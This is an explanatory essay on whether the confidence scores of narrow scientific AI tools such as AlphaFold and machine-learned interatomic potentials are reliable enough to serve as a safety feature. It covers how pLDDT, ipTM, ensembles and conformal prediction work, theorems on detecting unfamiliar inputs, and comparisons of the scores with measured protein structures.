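# Whether self-reported uncertainty can make narrow scientific AI tools safe to rely on

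## The argument and how confidence scores work

Many scientific AI models answer only one kind of question. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape into which a protein folds from the sequence of its residues, the small units that form the protein chain. An interatomic potential predicts the energies of atoms and the forces between them, so that chemists can simulate a material without repeating a slow quantum-mechanical calculation at every step. Models like these are narrow tools, which return an answer and take no action. A general agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of task, using software and other tools.

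Many narrow tools return a confidence score with each answer, which estimates how accurate the answer is. Users want this score because they can rarely check the answer. Determining a single protein structure can take months or years, and laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 unique proteins when *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the model. A year later, the public database of AlphaFold predictions held 214 million structures, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). For most of those proteins, there is no measured structure to compare with the prediction.

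Supporters of tool AI, the proposal to build AI that informs people's decisions instead of AI that acts on goals, sometimes count the score as a safety feature. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A narrow tool answers one kind of question and does not act.
2. Its main danger is therefore error: somebody relies on a wrong answer.
3. Errors concentrate on unfamiliar inputs, that is, inputs unlike the training data in a way that matters for the answer.
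4. The confidence score falls on those inputs.
5. The user heeds the score, and checks or discards the answers that score low.
6. So relying on a narrow tool is safer than relying on a general agent.

AlphaFold's developers have made claims close to premises 4 and 5, though they were concerned more with usefulness than with safety. Jumper and colleagues wrote that the model's estimates of its own reliability "should enable the confident use of these predictions". Google DeepMind (2021) told users not to interpret regions with very low scores, except as a hint that those regions may have no fixed shape.

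Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it describes the model and not always the setting in which it is used. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that the two major software suites for X-ray crystallography now read AlphaFold's scores and remove the low-confidence regions, so a program, not a person, acts on the scores. Premise 2 leaves out misuse. A confidence score does not stop someone from using a correct answer to cause harm.

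On premise 3, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) argue in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* that these potentials fail systematically, typically on chemical surroundings that the training data underrepresent. Tests on inputs from outside the training data bear on premises 3 and 4. For instance, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered a protein's binding pocket until the small molecule it holds should no longer fit, then looked at where the models placed the molecule. Comparisons of scores with measured structures and mathematical work on detecting unfamiliar inputs also bear on premise 4. So does the record of projects that keep only their best-scoring candidates, because a search for high scores will also turn up answers whose scores are too high. The relevant evidence on premise 5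 is how people behave when they see a score. Regulated chemistry offers an alternative that depends less on the user's judgement, because people there set a model's limits of use from outside.

Premises 1 to 5 do not cover general agents, so they cannot show that a tool is safer than an agent unless agents do worse on the same points. Determining whether they do requires direct comparisons of the two.

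### A network that predicts its own error

AlphaFold's main score, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), estimates the grade a prediction would get if it were compared with the measured structure. According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, each residue's grade is based on its distances to the atoms within 15 ångströms (Å) of it in the measured structure; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The grade is the average of the shares of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. For example, if a residue has 20 such neighbours and the prediction reproduces 12, 16, 18 and 20 of the distances at the four tolerances, the shares are 60, 80, 90 and 100%, and the grade is 82.5 out of 100.

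During training the developers have the measured structures and can compute the true grade of every residue. A small network at the end of AlphaFold reads the model's final internal activations for a residue and learns to predict the grade, as a choice among classes. Kenlay, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *ABodyBuilder3*, who carried the method over to a model for antibodies, divided the scale into 50 classes, which makes each class two points wide. The network gives every class a probability, and training pushes probability towards the class that contains the true grade. When a user later submits a protein that nobody has measured, the same small network produces its 50 probabilities, and pLDDT is their weighted average:

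pLDDT = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₅₀c₅₀

Here p is the probability of a class and c is the grade at its centre. If the network puts probability 0.7 on the class centred at 91 and 0.3 on the class centred at 71, pLDDT is 85. The user sees only the 85, which a network with all its probability near 85 could also produce.

Later models vary the procedure. AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, meaning that it also predicts the molecules bound to a protein. It generates a structure by removing noise from atom positions in many steps, but its main training covers one step at a time and so produces no finished structure to grade. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, therefore had the model generate whole structures during training and trained the score on those. *SimpleFold* (2025) adds a score module to a folding model that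 was already trained and frozen. In all these versions the score is a second prediction, which the developers fitted to measured structures as they did the first. No step checks a new structure against a measured one, and premise 4 assumes that the score remains reliable where the structure prediction fails.

pLDDT is also local. Every residue of a protein can have the right surroundings while the whole protein sits at the wrong angle to its partner. For that there is ipTM, a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how accurately the model has placed two molecules relative to each other. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, takes the calculation apart. Lay the predicted pair of proteins over the measured pair so that the two coincide at one residue of protein A. The distance between the predicted and the measured position of a residue in protein B is then that residue's aligned error. The network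 learns to give probabilities for this error in 64 classes, each 0.5 Å wide, and a formula turns each possible error e into a credit between 0 and 1:

credit = 1 / (1 + (e/d₀)²)

The constant d₀ grows with the number of residues. It is about 8 Å for 500 residues, so an error of 8 Å gets half credit at that size. The program aligns on each residue of protein A in turn and averages the expected credit over all the residues of protein B. It then swaps the two proteins, repeats the calculation, and reports the highest average from either round.

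Because that average runs over a whole chain, ipTM also reflects parts unrelated to the contact between the proteins. Dunbrack's example is KRAS and RAF1, two signalling proteins. When he submitted only the parts that fold and bind, ipTM was 0.9. When he added 120 residues of shapeless chain to each protein, it fell to 0.59. About 41% of the KRAS chain was now shapeless and scored roughly 0.2 instead of 0.9, which accounts for nearly the whole drop. A user who took the lower number as a warning about the contact would have misread it. Dunbrack (2026) also notes in *Rēs ipSAE adhūc loquuntur* that AlphaFold 3 reports the higher of the two directional values, whereas Boltz-2, another co-folding model, reports them separately, so a cutoff that suits one program may not suit the other.

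These scores cover only the kind of error that their developers trained them to estimate. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of proteins designed to bind metals, notes that structural confidence measures do not directly estimate how tightly anything binds, which is usually what a drug chemist wants to know.

### Disagreement between models and distance from the training data

An ensemble estimates uncertainty without a trained error predictor. The developer makes several models that differ in some arbitrary respect, gives them all the same input, and takes the mean of their outputs as the answer and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of making the members, with 100 in each ensemble: resampling the training data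 for each member, starting each from different random values, saving copies of one model at different moments of its training, and switching off random parts of a single network on each run.

The spread measures how closely the members agree. Kurniawan and colleagues call this precision and warn against mistaking it for accuracy. Suppose four potentials put an energy at −10.1, −10.0, −10.0 and −9.9 electronvolts. Their standard deviation is only 0.08, but the true value may be −12, because models that learned from the same data can share a mistake. Mehdi and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own results. They ran four potentials on 3.76 million molecules and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 between the spread and the actual error, where 1 would mean that the spread ranked the molecules perfectly by error.

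Distance from the training data measures unfamiliarity directly. The developer describes each input by a list of numbers, which may be chemical features or the model's own internal activations, and computes how far a new input lies from the training examples. The result depends heavily on which features are chosen, since two molecules can be close on features that do not affect the answer. A model can also be wrong about inputs close to its training data. Mehdi and colleagues observe that potentials fit some surroundings badly even inside their training domain, for example rare combinations of elements or strained geometries.

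Kovalevskiy and colleagues refer to AlphaFold's "self-reported confidence metrics". Strictly, the phrase fits only scores like pLDDT and ipTM, which extra layers in the model compute from its own activations and output with the answer. Ensemble disagreement doesn't qualify, because someone has to compare several answers to get it. Distance scores don't either, because someone with access to the training data has to compute them. Mehdi and colleagues' method, PROBE, is a borderline case. It uses activations from inside a finished potential, but someone has to train a small separate classifier to read them and sort the potential's predictions into reliable and unreliable.

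This distinction matters because the argument assumes that the tool itself warns its user. If only the outside checks worked, the people who build and run those checks would deserve the credit, and the operators of a general agent might build some of the same checks.

### What a good score would have to get right

A low score can have more than one cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data or from a question that has no single answer, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, the kind Premise 4 concerns, comes from lack of knowledge, as when the training set holds nothing like the new input. Either kind can lower pLDDT. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and a low score there is correct even if the model has seen many similar stretches. For other proteins, the model has little information. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy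 drops substantially when the databases supply fewer than about 30 related sequences. The user cannot tell from the score alone which of these is the case.

Confidence scores can be judged by measures such as calibration and AUC. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. pLDDT is a grade, not a probability, so it is well calibrated if predicted grades match measured ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

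Suppose two tools give the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong. Tool A assigns 80% confidence to each. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5, so the user can't tell from the scores which two answers are wrong. Tool B assigns 99% to the eight right answers and 95% to the two wrong ones. Its AUC is 1, but its calibration is poor, because none of the answers it scored at 95% was right. Tool B is more useful to someone who knows to accept only answers scored above 97%. But finding that threshold requires a set of answers that have already been checked, and the threshold may change when the inputs do.

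Another weakness of calibration is that it describes an average over some population. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence. Of the 900 answers about familiar inputs, 860 are right. Of the 100 about unfamiliar inputs, 40 are right. The tool is right 900 times out of 1,000, as stated, but it is wrong on most of the unfamiliar inputs. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, hold that predictions must come with a well-calibrated confidence measure to be of practical use, and they checked pLDDT on recent entries in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. That is a sensible test set, but it includes only proteins whose structures someone was able to measure, so good calibration on it does not by itself establish premise 4.

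### From a score to a decision

A user who acts on confidence scores needs a reliance rule, which accepts answers above a chosen score and sends the rest for checking. Three numbers describe how such a rule performs: its coverage, which is the share of answers it accepts; the error rate among accepted answers; and the share of correct answers it sends for checking.

The hardest part of an antibody to predict is a loop that often determines what the antibody binds. On Kenlay and colleagues' test set of 100 antibodies, a pLDDT cutoff of 85 for this loop accepted about 32% of the structures, which is its coverage. In over 80% of those, the predicted loop was within 2 Å of the measured one (by RMSD, a typical distance between predicted and measured atom positions), so the error rate among accepted predictions was under 20% if 2 Å is the standard. The number of needless rejections depends on how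 many of the other 68 loops were also within 2 Å. If half were, the cutoff would send 34 good predictions for checking and accept only about 26 good ones.

Up to about six of the accepted antibodies would still be wrong. Each of those is an unknown unknown, a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence, so the user gets no warning. A stricter cutoff can reduce these errors, but fewer answers pass it. When Mehdi and colleagues raised PROBE's cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9, the accuracy of its labels rose from 83.2% to 93.2%, but the share of molecules with a confident label fell from 54.0% to 23.9%. They call that share coverage too, although it includes molecules confidently marked unreliable, so the share a user would accept is even smaller.

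No value of these numbers makes a tool safe to rely on in general, because that depends on what an unnoticed error costs. If a check always finds the error, then accepting an answer unchecked pays off only when

error rate among accepted answers × cost of an unnoticed error < cost of a check

At an error rate of 20%, the rule does harm once the loss from an unnoticed error exceeds five times the burden of a check. At 1%, the threshold is a hundred times. The error rate depends on the job, since a deviation that ruins one use is harmless in another. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, give the example of biologists who compare distantly related proteins to trace their evolution. The structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, so errors of about 1 Å may have little effect. Masters and colleagues warn that in drug discovery, small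 errors in a predicted structure can lead to wrong conclusions about whether and how tightly a molecule binds.

How safe it is to rely on a confidence score also depends heavily on whether an experiment follows. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that scientists treat AlphaFold predictions as hypotheses and verify the details by experiment, even where confidence is high. Crystallographers routinely do this when they use a prediction to help interpret their X-ray data. The method needs a starting model close to the real structure, so a badly wrong prediction will usually fail visibly and waste only some effort. Interatomic potentials are often used without such a test, and the score may be the only check on a prediction before it is used. A simulation or an automated screen uses these predictions in bulk and passes the results on, and large errors can corrupt the whole run, as Mehdi and colleagues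 note, before anyone notices them.

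## What theory says a model can know about its own ignorance

When nobody will check a prediction, the case for relying on it depends heavily on premise 4, that the score is lower for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have worked out when a procedure can guarantee something like this and when none can. Much of their work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, because the proofs are simplest there. Most of the reasoning, though not every theorem, also applies to tools that predict structures or energies.

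### The error estimate is also a prediction

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study the general problem behind scores like pLDDT, which they call loss prediction. The task is an ordinary regression problem in which an estimator uses a trained model and some labelled examples to predict the size of the model's error on each new input. They judge the estimator by the average squared error of its predictions over the distribution that supplied the examples. Inputs that are very rare in that distribution add almost nothing to the average, so an estimator can score very well overall and still be useless on them.

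The estimator also has no separate source of information. If an unfamiliar protein produces nearly the same activations in AlphaFold as a familiar one, the score network returns nearly the same confidence score, whether or not the predicted structure is right.

A classifier that outputs probabilities already implies an estimate of its own error. If it gives a molecule an 80% chance of being toxic, it implies a 20% chance that the label "toxic" is wrong. Gollakota and colleagues proved, for classifiers with two classes, that a separate error estimator can improve on this implied estimate only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the estimator can pick out. So an extra output for predicting error either adds little or exposes a flaw that the developers could have corrected in the main output. AlphaFold is different because it predicts atom positions, which alone imply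 no error estimate, so a network that scores its predictions does add something. Gollakota and colleagues are more hopeful about estimators with information that the model lacked. Their example is a hospital that could use its patients' medical histories as an outside check on an X-ray classifier built elsewhere.

These limits directly affect rules for when to rely on a model's answers. An ideal rule would reject all the wrong answers before any right ones. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), how far a real rule falls short of this ideal depends closely on how well the model predicts its own mistakes.

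A further problem for premise 4 is that a classifier's confidence measures only how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that whether the input belongs to any of those classes is a separate question. A model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has whatever feature the model uses to separate the two.

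Measuring distance from the training data doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure, computed on the network's internal features, separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues also tested confidence-based scores on 14 larger image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

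A model can be trained with an extra class for "none of the above", but the developer has to guess what unfamiliar inputs will be like, since by definition nobody has collected them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none of the above". It successfully flagged bottles and cans but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

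### When detection can be learned

Could a better method get round these failures? Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked under what conditions any method could. In their setting, a developer has a number of training examples, all of them familiar and each with a class label. Once the model is in use, a share π of its inputs is unfamiliar. The developer knows neither π nor anything about what the unfamiliar inputs look like, and has to produce a rule that classifies the familiar inputs correctly and flags the others. In the simplest version, the rule's risk is the share of inputs it gets wrong:

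risk = (1 − π) × error rate on familiar inputs + π × error rate on unfamiliar inputs

Detection of unfamiliar inputs is learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule, which may still make mistakes. The procedure must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the developer considers possible.

Even that cannot be guaranteed when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, so that some inputs could be either. Suppose a fifth of the familiar inputs and a fifth of the unfamiliar ones fall in a shared region, and everything else is easy to tell apart. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts the shared region and gets 2% of all inputs wrong, while flagging it would get 18% wrong. If 90% are unfamiliar, the figures swap and flagging is best. The training data contain only familiar inputs,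 so they are the same in both cases, and developers cannot learn from them which rule to choose, however much data they collect.

Fang and colleagues proved that if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible, detecting the unfamiliar ones can't be learned with any class of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. For common neural-network detectors with a single familiar class, detection is unlearnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap in even one possible combination. Overlap can arise in science when a model's input omits something relevant. For example, some proteins change shape with the acidity of their surroundings, and a model that receives only the sequence can't distinguish familiar acidity from unfamiliar acidity.

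Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is not learnable in general. Fang and colleagues showed this for rules of limited complexity, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to rules of any complexity. The paper uses a simple case to disprove a more hopeful conjecture from the earlier work. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all the unfamiliar ones sit at a single point, and the familiar ones lie elsewhere. A rule that excluded just that point would make no mistakes, but a finite set of familiar numbers leaves infinitely many places where the point could be. The developer can accept the gaps between the training examples and risk missing the unfamiliar point, or flag the gaps and reject a great many familiar inputs.

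Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if we assume only that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no training procedure can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π), where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%. A rule that accepts every input has a risk of 10%, so in the worst case detection reduces the risk by at most one percentage point.

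### Conditions that restore learnability

Fang and colleagues found several conditions under which detection becomes learnable. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Fully connected networks can then learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, provided the network is large enough and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Protein sequences of a given length are finite in number, but there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 residues. The guarantee depends on accumulating examples, so it is of little use when the archive of measured structures covers only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

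Another condition, which they call compatibility, is that a single rule performs close to the best possible on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might turn up. When there are only finitely many familiar distributions to consider, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. They also proved that detection is learnable when some rule makes no mistakes and the inputs, familiar and unfamiliar together, are spread fairly evenly over a limited region, so that unfamiliar inputs can't be concentrated in a tiny part of it and go unnoticed.

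Perhaps the most natural condition is a gap, where every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. A developer can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input. Its only mistakes are flags on familiar inputs, which become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

How many examples that takes is where Garov and Chaudhuri refine the theory. They call detection uniformly learnable if the developer can state in advance a number of examples that will suffice, whatever the true distributions turn out to be. It is non-uniformly learnable if the procedure is sure to finish with a good rule, but the number it needs depends on the distributions and has no upper limit. Several negative results become positive under this weaker standard:

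| What the developer may assume, besides no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum size for the familiar region |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs thin out smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known maximum size for the familiar region |
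| The familiar region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and no single point or boundary holds a concentration of inputs | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Non-uniform learnability is an improvement on impossibility, but it suits developers who can keep collecting examples until the procedure stops. Developers training a structure predictor are largely limited to the existing archive.

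All these conditions are partly assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, so familiar data can't confirm them. If the developer assumes a gap of 2 units and the true gap is 1, the rule will accept some unfamiliar inputs, and the developer can't discover this from the training set. Small gaps are also likely in the cases that matter to a scientist. A protein with a mutated binding pocket, for example, may differ from a training example in only a few residues. Fang and colleagues regard the theory of inputs this close to the training data as an open question, and they conclude that nobody should expect a detection method that works everywhere.

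### When no setting of the model fits

An uncertainty score can also fail on inputs that resemble the training data if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its adjustable parameters reproduces all the training data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) argue that misspecification now causes more error than a lack of data in many interatomic potentials. Developers often keep a potential simple so that simulations run fast. Meanwhile, they can now produce training data in bulk with quantum-mechanical calculations, which contain almost no noise.

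When a model is misspecified, more data can reduce an ensemble's disagreement, and so its reported uncertainty, without making it more accurate. Suppose the truth is the curve y = x² between −1 and 1, and the model can only draw straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of one third, so at x = 1, where the true value is 1, it is wrong by 0.67. If we train an ensemble of lines, each on its own random sample of 100 points from the curve, their predictions at x = 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 10,000 points per line, the standard deviation drops to about 0.007, but the error is still 0.67.

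Bayesian inference, on which Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI proposal also relies, has the same problem in its standard form. It gives each parameter setting a weight according to how well the setting fits N training examples:

weight ∝ prior weight × exp(−N × s² / ε²)

Let s² be the setting's mean squared error and ε the noise the method assumes in the data. Suppose two settings have equal prior weights and s²/ε² values of 1.00 and 1.01. The slightly better one has 2.7 times the weight of the other after 100 examples, and about 10⁴³ times the weight after 10,000. Both settings are wrong, but the method now gives practically all the weight to one of them. Perez and colleagues derive that any method that minimises average error collapses onto a single setting in this way, and note that ensembles of potentials are typically overconfident.

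The collapse also makes these methods worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They use disagreement between models to measure epistemic uncertainty, and with unlimited familiar data that disagreement would vanish for every input, including unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues observed the start of this in a three-class Bayesian image classifier. As they increased the amount of familiar training data, its ability to detect unfamiliar images declined towards that of a single non-Bayesian model.

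A developer can still estimate the errors of a misspecified model by allowing for the misspecification. For each training example, Perez and colleagues find the parameter setting that matches that example exactly and otherwise keeps the overall error as low as possible. In a misspecified model, these settings continue to differ no matter how much data there is. The method draws a box around all of them, samples 500 settings from the box, and uses the highest and lowest predictions as a range. In a test on an interatomic potential for tungsten, the reference value fell outside the range for 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces.

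Those test cases were a held-out part of the same dataset, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. More impressively, the ranges also contained the reference values for a series of material properties absent from the training data, such as the energies of different crystal structures. Some of the ranges were too wide to be very informative. For surface energies, the spread was about four times the typical error. Still, this is evidence that an uncertainty estimate can be much better when its designers have identified the dominant kind of error.

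### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers something that none of the scores above have, a guarantee that holds for any model, however bad. Instead of a score, it attaches to each input X a set of possible answers C(X), usually a range, which contains the true answer Y with a probability that the user chooses:

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1, the ranges contain the truth at least 90% of the time. In the most common version, the developer sets aside checked examples not used in training and records the size of the model's error on each. If there are 99 examples, the developer takes the 90th smallest error, say 0.2 electronvolts, and gives every future prediction a range of ±0.2 electronvolts.

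The proof assumes only that the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones. This means that reordering the 100 cases would not change the probabilities, as is true of random draws from one population. The new case's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the truth.

Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a method can reach 90% coverage by covering every sample of the kinds it has seen and failing on the unseen kinds. A guarantee for each separate input would be far better, but *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the data, any method offering one would have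 to give ranges of infinite expected length.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Tibshirani and colleagues demonstrated this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, the ranges contained 90.2% of the true values on an ordinary test set, but only 82.2% on a test set deliberately skewed towards certain inputs.

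They also showed how to repair the guarantee when the shift is known. Each checked example x gets a weight,

w(x) = how common x is among the new inputs / how common it was among the checked examples

and errors on heavily weighted examples count for more when the developer chooses the width of the range. With the correct weights, the ranges contained 90.8% of the values on the skewed test set. When Tibshirani and colleagues instead estimated the weights from a batch of new inputs whose answers they withheld, the figure was 91.0%.

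The correction handles a changed mix of inputs well, but it assumes that the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed and that the new inputs are of kinds the old data included. If the new input's weight is more than a share α of the total, the range becomes infinitely wide. That is the right response to an input with almost no precedent, but it only happens if someone knows or can estimate the weight. For an input that could never have occurred in the old data, the weight isn't defined, so the method doesn't apply.

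Later work extends the guarantee to some kinds of distribution shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) covers shifts that depend on the training data, as happens when scientists use a model to choose their next experiments. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive a minimum coverage for shifts of limited size, though maintaining coverage in their experiments required larger prediction sets. Both guarantees depend on knowing something about the shift.

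Without any such knowledge, no method can give ranges of finite width and guarantee the reliability of every one of them, as Chencheng Fang (2026) proved in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*. The method must issue each range before the outcome is known, and an unexpected shift can put the outcome anywhere. A method can control its average miss rate over time, if it learns the true outcome after each prediction. An existing technique does this by widening the next range after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit. With a target of 10% misses and a typical adjustment speed, the actual miss rate is at most 25% after 20 predictions and at most 10.3% after 1,000. A power-grid operator can use this technique because the actual demand is soon known, but a biologist who consults the AlphaFold database mostly can't, because the true structure of most proteins never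 becomes available.

### The same flag with a different mix of inputs

Knowing that a detector works as advertised isn't enough to tell a user how far to rely on the answers it leaves unflagged. Suppose a detector flags 70% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones. The tool is wrong on 60% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and within each group its errors are independent of the flag. The user accepts every unflagged answer.

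Suppose a user accepts 30% of a tool's answers on unfamiliar inputs, of which 60% are wrong, and 90% of its answers on familiar inputs, of which 5% are wrong. If 5% of 20,000 answers concern unfamiliar inputs, the user accepts 300 unfamiliar answers with 180 errors and 17,100 familiar ones with 855 errors, so about 5.9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, as they might be when a laboratory turns to a new family of proteins, the user accepts 3,000 unfamiliar answers with 1,800 errors and 9,000 familiar ones with 450 errors, so 18.75% of the accepted answers are wrong.

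The flag still catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%, and its AUC for telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs is the same, because that measure doesn't depend on the mix. A published test of the flag would therefore not reveal the difference. But the rise from 5.9% to 18.75% can reverse a decision. At 5.9%, accepting answers unchecked is the better choice as long as an unnoticed error costs less than about 17 times as much as a check. At 18.75%, that limit falls to about five times.

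An attentive user could tell that something had changed, because the share of flagged answers rises from 13% to 40%. If the 70% and 10% rates still hold, the user can work out the new mix and adjust for it. The weights in conformal prediction use the same idea, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates with two groups whose frequencies change. The 70% rate is the one in doubt, because it comes from one collection of unfamiliar inputs, and a detector can do well on one collection and badly on another, as with the hamsters and bottles.

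Defenders of confidence scores can fairly reply to most of this that the impossibility theorems concern the worst case. The theorems show that every training procedure fails on some combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but not that proteins or crystals form such a combination. Garov and Chaudhuri make this point themselves, noting that detectors work reasonably well on a number of benchmarks and suggesting that real data may have helpful properties, such as wide gaps, that the worst case lacks. Natural proteins share ancestors and obey the same physics, so errors on them plausibly leave some trace that a score network can learn to detect. But no theorem guarantees this, so researchers have to measure how often a real score fails by comparing it with checked answers.

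## Confidence scores checked against measured structures

The public database of AlphaFold predictions comes from AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, so researchers have had several years to compare its confidence scores with measurements. An X-ray experiment yields a map of electron density, and a crystallographer fits an atomic model into the map and deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank. Most checks compare a prediction with the deposited model, which leaves some doubt because parts of a map can be unclear. Some structural biologists have argued that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate than the deposited models that differed from them.

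In 2023, Terwilliger and colleagues tested this idea on 102 density maps that they had computed without using the deposited models. They used AlphaFold predictions as a starting point, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the deposited models fitted the maps much better, with a mean correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

They then laid each prediction over its deposited model and measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its measured position. Proteins flex, so some of this distance isn't error. To estimate how much, they made the same comparison between pairs of measured structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals.

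| | Median distance | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is clearly informative, since errors grow from each band to the next as the score falls. The top row matters most to a user who relies on high scores. Accepting only residues that scored above 90 would have kept 86% of this sample, but a tenth of those residues were more than 2 Å from their measured positions. That is twice the rate between two crystals of the same protein. At that error rate, accepting residues unchecked is worthwhile only if the harm from an unnoticed error is less than the effort of ten checks.

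Because pLDDT is a local score, it doesn't estimate part of the error in the top row. The prediction for a long protein can be slightly bent, or have one section at the wrong angle, so two residues can both deserve a score of 95 even though the distance between them is wrong. The typical prediction got the distance between atoms wrong by 0.1 Å when they were 4 to 8 Å apart, and by 0.7 Å when they were about 50 Å apart. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction towards the measured structure, the median deviation per protein fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å.

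Bending doesn't explain the errors in side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone and make many of its contacts with other molecules. To examine these separately, the researchers moved each predicted side chain onto the measured backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains had a different conformation from the deposited model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the density map. The figures for pairs of crystals were 6% and 2%. Predictions were no better for residues important enough to be named in the publications describing these structures. Of those 733 residues, 53 had a predicted side chain that was incompatible with the map, also 7%.

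These proteins were relatively easy for AlphaFold. In this sample, 86% of residues scored above 90 and 2% scored below 70, compared with 36% and 42% in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins. Another 2% of the sample scored between 70 and 80, so the lower rows of the table are based on few residues.

### Low scores on good predictions

A score can also be too low, leading the user to check or discard a good prediction. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025), a survey of predictions for human proteins, sorts the regions scoring below 70 by whether the chain packs against the rest of the protein, as folded chains do, and whether its geometry, including bond angles, is physically plausible. Anyone can compute both properties from the prediction itself. Many regions fail both tests. They form wide, empty loops, which the paper calls barbed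 wire, and their coordinates give no information about the real shape. Other regions pass both tests, and some of these are nearly accurate.

The most extreme examples are two subunits of eukaryotic translation initiation factor 3, a large complex that helps cells start making a protein. AlphaFold gave one a low confidence score and the other a very low one, yet both predictions align closely with a structure measured by electron microscopy. A user who applied the customary cutoff of 70 would have thrown away large parts of both.

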